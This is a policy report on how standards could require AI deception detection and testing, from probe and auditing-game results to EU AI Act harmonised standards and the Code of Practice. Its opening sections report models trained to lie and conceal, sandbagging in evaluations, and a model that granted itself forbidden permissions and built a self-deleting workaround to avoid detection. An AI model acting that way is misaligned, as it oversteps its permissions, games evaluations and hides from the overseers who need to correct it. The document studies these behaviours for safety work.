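Lie-detection probes did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of these models, including some that assumed the user was a woman, chose their words accordingly, and denied having any idea of the user's gender. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which takes measurements while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The best detector was another AI model that read the lying model's written reasoning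 and needed no access to its activations. It scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

A good overall score can also hide a poor result at the threshold that matters. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning a deceptive example would nearly always score higher than a harmless one. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The test was also indirect, because the researchers replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini, which had done the deceiving, through a different model and probed that one.

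### Searching for internal features

A probe finds only what its builders thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, then check which features are active when the model does something suspicious. They can also turn a feature up or down, which they call steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The result is a list of labelled features, but the labels are interpretations, so the method has no obvious error rate.

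Anthropic has published some of the best examples of interpretability revealing more than a model's text did. In 2026, its researchers found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had given itself permissions it was not supposed to have and designed the workaround to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active inside the model, and a tool that translates activations into sentences described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

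In another case, features for secrecy and evasion were active while the model wrote a workaround for a safety block, though its text mentioned neither. But the translation tool's output suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

These cases are evidence that internal methods can add something, but they don't show how often. Anthropic was mostly studying conversations in which the model had already misbehaved, and nobody could confirm what the model intended. Anthropic made a similar claim about a later model, Mythos 5. It reported that the model's internals indicated that it was aware of breaking rules as it broke them, and that it sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so.

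Sparse autoencoders have a weaker record when researchers compare them with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that probes built on their features did worse than ordinary probes when training data was plentiful and balanced. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), says that an apparent advantage for sparse autoencoders in the same line of work shrank once the researchers gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from a whole text. These results matter less for detecting hidden aims, because an ordinary probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has none.

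### Hunting for a planted flaw

Researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw, so that they know the right answer, and ask someone else to find it. They can then measure how many flaws the searchers find and, if some of the models have no flaw, how many of those the searchers wrongly flag.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses about the flaw, and the attempt succeeded if at least one was right.

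The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a helper model write varied openings for the flawed model to continue as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Five tools that did use internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points for the models trained hardest against confessing.

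Looking at a model's internal features sometimes helped a lot. In one group of attempts, chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 tries, and using a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight. But a tool that wrote the first words of the model's answers exposed it 15 times.

Part of the trouble was the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that sometimes had the right clue but didn't use it. When features in a model that cheated on coding tests pointed to programming competitions, the investigator's questions were general ones about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

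Human auditors also struggled. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team examined five models, two of which had learned to underperform deliberately in evaluations. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged the three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin flips. Probes correctly flagged one model, but harmless quirks in others set off false alarms.

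The most useful method in that game was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored both underperformers to full performance. It did not reliably identify them, because some models that weren't hiding ability also improved. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is can use the higher score without deciding whether the model was hiding ability.

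### A sample clause

A standard that required a probe might include this clause:

"The developer shall train a deception probe by the procedure in Annex D and apply it to the model's answers to the 500 questions in Annex E. The probe shall flag no more than 10 answers."

An auditor could count the flags, so the clause seems to satisfy the ISO/IEC rule that requirements must be verifiable, but it is unclear what the count means.

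Researchers testing a deception detector on a real model have no known right answers to check it against. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to fool its owner or may just have learned that whining opens doors. The same doubt applies to language models, which may also be playing a role or sincerely believe a false statement suggested by a prompt. Cooney and colleagues add that proving a model is lying is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test their detectors only on lies that someone can already detect.

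Two teams might agree on the count if Annex D were detailed enough. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt a well-known probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate, but they could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent mistake in its code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual word fragments instead of first averaging the scores for each answer. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in one of the original tests. A standard could avoid such confusion by supplying the code.

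The limit of 10 flags is the hardest part to defend. An entirely honest model would get about 5, because the threshold lets 1% of harmless answers trigger the alarm. Now suppose that a model lies in 25 of its 500 answers and the probe catches 19% of lies, close to the figure in *AgentDecept* at its stricter setting. The expected number of flags is

25 × 0.19 + 475 × 0.01 ≈ 9.5

so the lying model would pass about 65% of the time. A lower limit would catch it more often but would also fail more honest models.

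The clause would also give developers a reason to keep training a model until the probe stopped flagging it. The model might become honest, or it might learn to lie in a way the probe can't detect. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models trained to evade them, but they consider such tests an important next step.

A committee could make better use of planted flaws by setting a pass mark for the auditors:

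"Before examining the model, the assessors shall identify the planted flaw in at least 8 of the 10 flawed models in Annex F, and shall report a flaw in no more than 1 of the 10 sound models."

This clause has a known right answer, and anyone can check the result. Taylor and colleagues used a similar rule. To win, their team had to be at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, and no more than 50% confident that any other model was. The team also had to support its findings of underperformance with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

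Few of today's auditors would qualify. The best overall rate of finding flaws in *AuditBench* was 58%, and an investigator with that chance of finding each flaw would find 8 or more out of 10 only about 14% of the time. The committee would also have to choose the practice models carefully, because the same auditor could qualify on one set and fail on another. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that showed the same planted quirk about equally often. Training had damaged one of them so that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and a simple internal tool found fewer clues to the quirk in that model. Across 19 such models, the tool tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

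### Explaining a decision to a user

Existing texts on interpretability mostly address problems other than detecting deception in models. ISO published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability, in September 2025. According to ISO (2025), it describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of groups such as companies, policymakers and end users, and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives. Its stated scope includes no requirement to search a model for deception.

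Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is binding and aims to help users. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A bank, for example, should be able to understand what its loan software's risk score means.

An explanation can be useful to a bank and still miss a model's hidden aim. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another copy read the summaries and decided. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. If a rejected applicant asked for an explanation, the bank could point to these criticisms, which did lead to the decision. Someone would have to compare many applications, or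 examine the model itself, to find out why the criticisms were there. Even then, Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily tell whether the model was scheming or had just picked up a habit.

### Three duties a standard could impose

"Requiring interpretability" could mean any of three duties:

| Duty | Sample clause | What an auditor could verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| To perform a check | "The developer shall examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception before release, and report the methods, their error rates and the results." | That the developer did the work and reported it | A feeble check conforms |
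| To give access | "The developer shall allow an independent assessor to record the model's activations and to train copies of it." | That the access worked | The assessor may find nothing |
| To pass | "The model shall stay below the limit in Annex D." | The score, but not whether the model deceives | It rewards models that fool the check |

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, and the distinction helps in choosing between these duties. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that a detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes. The weak hope, which they find plausible, is that detectors can be one useful tool among several. No committee could justify a duty to pass today, because it depends on the strong hope, but the other two duties need only the weak one.

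The argument against requiring a check is that the requirement would keep weak methods in use. This could have happened with the probe that Cooney and colleagues corrected. A committee that read the original result in 2025 might reasonably have named that probe in a standard. By June 2026, developers would have been paying for a test that did barely better than chance on models trained to lie. They might also have advertised the results, and a customer who read that a model had "passed an internal deception scan" would probably have felt safer than the evidence justified.

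Supporters of the duty can reply that evidence is scarce partly because few people have had to produce any. Taylor and colleagues used ten models and one team of searchers across all their games, too few to estimate how often their methods work. If 20 developers each had to test their methods on planted flaws and publish the misses and false alarms, researchers would learn much more within a year or two.

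The objection about freezing is strong against a clause that names a particular probe, but the sample clause in the table leaves the method open. A committee could make it harder to pass off a weak check as a good one by also requiring the developer to compare its method with a simpler alternative, such as questioning the model or reading its written reasoning. *AuditBench* suggests that the simpler alternative would often perform better, which would also be useful to know.

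A common format for results would also help. Anthropic's internal check for awareness of being tested uses a scale from 1 to 10, but cheema found it unclear how common the awareness was, because the wording was confusing and the results were incomplete. If another developer chose a different scale, nobody could compare the two sets of results.

A duty to give access is the easiest of the three to defend now, because it names no method and so can't lock one in. The duty should cover more than activations. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the best method required permission to train the models, and the best tool in *AuditBench* needed models to continue plain text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without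 access to the model's internals and training data.

Giving assessors access to a model's internals creates a security risk. Anyone who stole a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without its safeguards, so assessors might have to work on the developer's own computers. The duty to provide access would also have to fall on the model's developer, because a company that rents a chatbot over the internet cannot see its internals. EU law already contains a limited version of this duty. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The article does not mention activations, but a standard could require access to them.

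## The European dispute over how specific harmonised standards should be

In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A vague standard can therefore protect a company that has done very little testing.

### Who supplies the detail

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set essential requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements are very general. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and gives no figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, so members of the European Parliament can agree that buildings should be safe and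 leave details such as the sulphur content of gravel to standards.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the original 2023 request and lists ten subjects for standards, from risk management to conformity assessment. Under Annex II, the standards must include methods for verification, validation and testing "where applicable", along with "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". Read alone, this passage could lead a committee to start writing test protocols.

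Other passages support looser wording. In recital 7, the Commission describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". For accuracy, it wants standards that require providers (the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name) to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their metrics and levels. That wording leaves the choice of level to the provider. The Commission wants metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". A committee could therefore leave out every pass mark and argue that it had done what the Commission asked.

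Two other conditions affect which tests a committee could name. The standards must take account of the "state of the art". The Commission defines this as accepted good practice, which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". That would count against most of today's interpretability checks. The Commission also wants committees to avoid chains of normative references, in which one standard cites a second that cites a third. A committee can't claim that a clause covers legal requirements if the clause only cites another standard that addresses them. A committee that wants a test to count towards the presumption of conformity therefore has a reason to write out the procedure in full.

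### One accuracy threshold for two products

In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, described the standards it hoped to see. It wanted requirements for AI systems and products, because existing international standards tend to focus on the organisations that use AI. It also wanted the standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" and to apply across sectors as far as possible.

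It is hard for a standard to be both prescriptive and general. Suppose one required every high-risk system to be at least 95% accurate. If 10 out of every 1,000 medical scans show a tumour, software that always answered "no tumour" would be right about the other 990 and pass with 99% accuracy, despite missing every tumour.

Another company sells software that predicts which job applicants would still be in the job after a year. Suppose experienced recruiters are right 60% of the time and the software is right 70% of the time. The software is better than the recruiters and might be useful, but it would fall 25 percentage points short of the standard and be rejected, even though the standard would approve a useless product.

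The committee could write a better requirement for the scans, such as "The system shall find at least 95% of tumours and flag no more than 5% of healthy scans." But those figures would be unrealistic for a system that assesses job applicants, whose future performance is much harder to predict. The committee could instead write "The provider shall choose a metric and threshold suited to the system's purpose." This wording works for both products, but it would let the tumour company choose overall accuracy and advertise its 99%.

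The Joint Research Centre accepted that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and it made similar concessions about human oversight and robustness. Its solution was to set general requirements for how providers choose their metrics and thresholds, and for the evidence they need to show that those choices are appropriate.

Such requirements can be precise. For example, a standard could state: "If fewer than 5% of cases are positive, the provider shall report the share of positive cases that the system finds." This applies in any sector, and any auditor can check it. The company whose program always answers "no tumour" would have to report that it finds 0% of tumours. The clause would not limit how many tumours a program may miss, because the right limit depends on the disease, the alternatives and what happens to patients who get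 a false alarm.

Standards for individual products could settle such questions. The Commission's request allows requirements for particular sectors, and the Joint Research Centre mentions work on accuracy standards for language processing and computer vision. But even these categories are broad. Computer vision includes software that reads medical scans and software that reads number plates, and the acceptable error rate is probably different for each.

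In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that one of the main problems was the "level of granularity of technical requirements". It didn't say whether the drafts were too general or too detailed, but its checklist suggests that it was more worried about drafts that were too general. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively. Its requirements should also apply to the product, not to the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

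### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management systems, could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Using the standard would have saved Europe a lot of drafting, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act have "foundational differences" in what they mean by risk, and that the management systems they require have different objectives.

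ISO's management-system standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a company's software rejects older job applicants and they never find out. The company faces little risk of a lawsuit or a scandal, but the applicants are harmed just as much. A company that looked only at risks to itself might decide that the software was fine.

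The contrast is less sharp in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect people and society. But Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a European harmonised standard can't let providers pick from a list of controls, the way ISO/IEC 42001 does. He describes balancing flexibility and prescriptiveness as one of the challenges in drafting the European replacement.

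The Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard had the wrong purpose. None of the objections above is about missing tests, and a replacement could fix the purpose without naming any evaluations. ISO/IEC 42001 later became an ordinary European standard, but companies that follow it get no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### What EN 18286 requires

The replacement is EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standards bodies announce its publication and write that it "changes everything".

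It changes less for testing. The relevant clause appears in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to national bodies in October 2025. They could comment on it before publication, so the final wording may differ. Under clause 8.4 of the draft, the provider must write test plans and procedures that:

- suit the system's intended purpose and the ways people might foreseeably misuse it;
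- include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results;
- follow best practice and are reproducible, which includes describing the test conditions.

The provider must also turn its legal duties into product requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. It must then keep written evidence of the test results and of any follow-up action needed.

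This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001. The provider can't drop testing from a list of controls, and it can't decide after a test what counts as a good result, because the limits belong in the test procedures. If the provider describes the test conditions properly, another laboratory should be able to repeat the test.

But the provider chooses the test and the limits. The draft mentions fall detectors, which call for help when an elderly person falls, as an example of a product whose maker might develop its own technical solution. One company might test its detector on 500 recorded falls and require it to notice 95% of them. A second might use the same recordings but require only 80%, because it wants fewer false alarms. The first detector could miss up to 25 falls and still pass, while the second could miss up to 100. Both companies would have numerical limits and reproducible tests, and both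 could argue that their limits suit the product.

The clause belongs at degree 1 on the six-degree scale because it does not name a particular danger or even a kind of method, such as red-teaming. It is better than "The organisation shall assess the risks" because it requires limits and reproducibility, but a customer still couldn't use it to compare two products.

The draft has no normative references, as CEN-CENELEC states in clause 2, so it does not require any outside test by reference either. It mentions the drafts on risk management and accuracy only as documents a provider can use or consult.

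Annex ZA also limits what a company gains from the standard. Under the Commission's request, this annex must show which clauses correspond to which provisions of the AI Act and which relevant requirements the standard doesn't cover. EN 18286 is mainly meant to cover Article 17. A company that follows it can be presumed to have a proper quality management system, but still has to show by other means that its product meets Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A customer who sees "conforms to EN 18286" in a brochure could easily think it covers those requirements too.

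The Commission's checklist doesn't fit this standard well, because it calls for requirements on the product, while Article 17 is about how a company organises itself. The item about arbitrary choices is more relevant, and a critic could argue that it was meant to prevent choices like the one between 80% and 95%. The Commission still cited EN 18286. If the published text kept the draft's clause on testing, the Commission must have thought that limits a company sets for itself aren't arbitrary as long as the company can defend them.

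### The drafts on risk, accuracy and robustness

Later standards could be more specific, since they are meant to cover the essential requirements themselves. The public material gives only a little encouragement.

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* contains part of prEN 18228, the risk management draft that went out for enquiry in May 2026. Providers must set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines an acceptable risk as one that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Each provider therefore has to work out the current values of society and turn them into criteria for its own product.

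The draft has a chapter on testing, with headings on test plans, testing in real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. These cover how to organise tests, but none names a specific test. Examples of hazards appear in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. Under the draft, foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", so a provider can't ignore criminals because they are breaking its terms of service. The provider would still decide how to test for criminal use and how much of it to tolerate.

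The rest of the detail is supposed to come from a multi-part "trustworthiness framework". According to one abstract in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2, on accuracy and robustness, contains "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular applications. Accuracy now also has its own Part 4. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* states that this part will contain requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector.

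| Document | Subject | What is public about its approach | Likely degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Provider writes the test procedures and sets the limits | 1 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Provider sets criteria for acceptable risk | 1 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Concerns records of what a system does | Not a testing standard |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | General requirements, with a method for adapting them | Probably 3 or below |
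| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Requirements and guidance for all sectors | Too early to judge |

The last two rows are guesses based on abstracts, which may leave out a very specific annex. The committee also seems to be rearranging the series. The risk management draft refers to a Part 1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the May 2026 draft of Part 1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has only "Logging" in its title. A later DIN entry lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" but gives it an abstract about transparency.

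Part 4 matters most for pass marks. DIN dates the start of the project to 4 August 2026, two days after many companies would have had to meet the accuracy requirement under the AI Act's original timetable.

These documents will probably not include a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and leaves the duties for general-purpose models to other instruments. But they show how a European committee writes about testing when a law depends on the result.

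### Two court cases

The Commission has legal reasons to want more precision. One arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin, which James Elliott Construction built on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled, and the building cracked. The companies went to court over whether the rock had met the contract, which depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials.

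In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The Court could therefore interpret the standard as it would a regulation. It based this decision partly on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies and the Commission's duty to check the final drafts.

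In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards. Three were about toys, and the fourth described a method for simulating wear on coated objects to test for nickel release. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the non-profits because the public has an overriding interest in being able to read standards that form part of EU law.

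Together, the judgments support at least three arguments for more specific standards:

- People should be able to tell from a law what they have to do. "Suitable measures for acceptance" gives a company and a court very little to work with.
- The Commission can't seriously check whether a standard secures the protection in the Act if the standard leaves every important figure to the provider.
- Anyone can now ask to read a cited standard, so outsiders can point out that it contains no tests.

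The Commission appears to have acted on the second argument. It told the Ombudsman that it had revised its guidance and its template for requests after the James Elliott judgment, and that it keeps trying to improve its reviews "to avoid legal challenges". It used to hire outside consultants to assess standards, but its own staff assess the AI ones. Seven of its officials were registered observers on the committee at the time.

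However, the judgments don't require a committee to name a test, and even a precise standard doesn't settle every dispute. The standard in the Dublin case was a detailed engineering document with its own test methods, but the Court held that Irish judges didn't have to rely on those methods to decide whether the supplier had broken its contract.

Opponents of pass marks can also use this case law to argue that, if a standard is part of EU law, a private committee that chooses a pass mark is helping to write the law. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court has limited the power of EU institutions to hand over broad policy choices to outside bodies. Lawyers disagree about how far this applies to standards, but the legal risk increases with the importance of the choice. Specifying how to measure an error rate is technical work, but a committee that also decides how many errors the public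 should put up with may be making policy.

### Who should choose the number

Police might use software to compare faces in recorded video from a railway station with photographs of wanted people. If it checks 100,000 innocent passengers and wrongly matches 0.1% of them, investigators will have 100 innocent people to look into. A stricter setting might reduce this to 10, but the software would then miss more of the wanted people. Engineers can measure this trade-off accurately, but they can't determine by measurement how many innocent people the police should question for each suspect they find.

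Setting a pass mark for such software is partly a political choice, and the members of the standards committee, JTC 21, are unelected. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, counted 55% of the committee's 143 members as representing companies or consultancies, and argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025.

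Both counts could be right. They come from different dates and may cover different people, since not every expert answers a questionnaire. The categories also differ, so the campaigners might count a self-employed adviser as a "consultancy" while the committee counts the same person as an "independent". In either count, the label would be the same whether the adviser was working for a technology company or a charity.

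Outsiders would struggle to find out whom the experts work for. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The committee's online platform lists each expert's national standards body but not their employer. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents containing them.

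A head count is also only a rough measure of influence. National bodies cast the formal votes on a draft. An expert who attends every meeting and volunteers to write the text can also have far more effect than ten who rarely attend, and large companies can afford to send someone to do this.

The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that turning a law into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge, much of which is in companies, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is a good argument for involving industry engineers when a committee designs a test. It is a weaker argument for giving companies a say in the pass mark, since a company that will have to meet a limit has an interest in a generous one.

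When a standard leaves out the pass mark, someone still has to make the political choice of where to set it. Under the draft of EN 18286, that would be the company that makes the face-matching software. People who think a committee with many corporate members lacks the legitimacy to choose the number should be even less happy for one company to choose it, since consumer groups can at least object in a committee.

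### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. Similar rules already apply to the Commission's own expert groups.

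In response, the Commission accepts that the public can have access to a standard once the Official Journal has cited it, because the standard is then part of the law. It argues that a draft has no legal effect before then and that the Public.Resource.Org judgment doesn't apply to it. It also argues that minutes and experts' contributions never become part of the law, and that releasing them could harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission points out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after it is cited.

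This reading of the judgment is coherent, but it gives people a right to see the standard only after the committee has made its choices, and they may never learn who argued for which choice. People can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, but someone commenting on a limit of 80% won't know whether it was based on accident records or proposed by a company that scored 81%.

The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard, as long as the standard follows EU law and meets the essential requirements. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard whose pass mark is too weak to protect people, but if several pass marks would be good enough, the standards bodies choose which one to use.

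In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but made requests that it can't enforce. The finding covers only the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's jurisdiction. The decision therefore gives the Commission some protection from the charge that it neglected its duties, but doesn't settle whether this committee should choose pass marks.

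### What the different groups want

Industry has no single position on how specific standards should be. Companies want standards detailed enough to show what will satisfy the authorities, but flexible enough to let them keep their existing products and procedures. DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, has pressed for European standards to stay close to international ones, so that a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would not have to build a second system. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act and complained that the rules were unclear.

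Vague wording tends to hurt small companies most. Small Business Standards, which represents them, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That is some evidence against the claim that large companies control everything, although an organisation can chair a group without having the most people in it.

ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has experts in all of the committee's working groups. It pressed for "clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection and accountability" in EN 18286, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC supports the finished standard, which suggests it considers a verifiable process worth having even without a common test.

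The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, which it set up with Small Business Standards in 2023. The confederation has long argued that standards should not cover subjects that belong in legislation or collective bargaining, such as working conditions. A trade unionist might therefore welcome a precise method for measuring the errors of software that monitors warehouse workers, but object if engineers decided how closely an employer may watch those workers.

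The EU pays these groups to take part, because few of them could otherwise afford it. Its grants average about €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, and cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, costs and a shortage of specialist skills still make it hard for them to contribute to international standards.

Scholars have worried more about legitimacy. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standardisation, and that the standards bodies had little experience of fundamental rights.

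In 2024, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer hard ethical questions, but that vague standards leave those questions to AI developers. They therefore suggested that standards should specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use of AI could judge the results. For the face-matching software, the standard would set out how to measure wrongful matches and require the company to publish the figure. A police authority that answers to the public could then decide whether the figure was low enough.

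This would bring standards to degree 4, and in some cases degree 5, without requiring the committee to choose a pass mark. It suits products whose buyers can weigh the results and refuse to buy, but it suits dangerous capabilities much less well, because the customer who buys a chatbot is not the one harmed if someone else uses it to plan an attack.

For those cases, the legislature could choose the number. The EU's general framework for product law, available on EUR-Lex, allows lawmakers to put detailed technical specifications into legislation where health, safety or another public interest requires it. Committees would write the test method, and politicians would answer to voters for the limit. Lawmakers would probably take even longer than a committee to change the number, so this would work best for limits on the harm itself, such as how much a model is allowed to help a beginner. It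 would work badly for scores on a question set that might be outdated in 18 months.

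## Where dangerous-capability testing is specified instead

Developers of large language models will find their testing duties in the AI Act itself, a voluntary code of practice, their own safety policies, and a few American laws, rather than in EN 18286 or the other standards for high-risk systems. Most of the texts that set these duties name the dangers to test for, but very few specify which test to use.

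### Article 55 and its missing protocols

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do harm across the EU. These developers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from attackers.

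The article belongs at degree 3 because the only kind of method it names is adversarial testing. Its phrase "standardised protocols" sounds like a degree 4 requirement, but it doesn't cite any protocols.

A harmonised standard could supply the protocols, but the European Commission doesn't appear to have requested one. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act (2024), the Commission must request standards for all the requirements on high-risk systems, but it must do so for general-purpose models only "as applicable". Bertuzzi reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (2025) that the Commission chose to try the code of practice first, which could leave companies without a standard until at least 2030. In May 2026 the Commission's *General FAQ* still described the standards in development as covering only high-risk systems.

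Until a standard exists, a developer can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to convince the Commission that it complies by other means. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because the code carries no presumption of conformity.

### What the Code of Practice fixes

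Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The drafting took about nine months, compared with more than three years for the standard EN 18286. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

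The chapter settles some matters and leaves others to the developer:

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation | Which other risks to add |
| Methods | Some open-ended testing | Which other methods to use; the Code lists examples |
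| Effort | At least as much skill at drawing out the model's abilities as the likely attackers have | Who the likely attackers are |
| Time | At least 20 business days, as a guide for most evaluations | Whether a particular evaluation needs more or less |
| Evaluators | Qualified outsiders as well as the developer's own team, with exemptions | Which outsiders |
| Access | A version of the model with few safeguards and, "as appropriate", its activations | What is appropriate |
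| Limits | Measurable levels of risk, a safety margin, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where the levels lie |

The Code is at degree 2 for the four named risks and reaches degree 3 by requiring open-ended testing. Its examples of other methods include question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies and "model organisms" (models with deliberately planted flaws). Because these are only examples, a developer could leave out uplift studies if it could defend its other methods as appropriate and state of the art.

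The Code doesn't mention a budget, but a developer can still break its rule on effort by spending too little on an evaluation. If the developer's own scenario involves a gang of criminals with $50,000 to spend on computing, an evaluation that gave the model $50 worth would break the rule. Developers must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Evaluators might examine the model's activations to do this, but the Code doesn't require interpretability checks.

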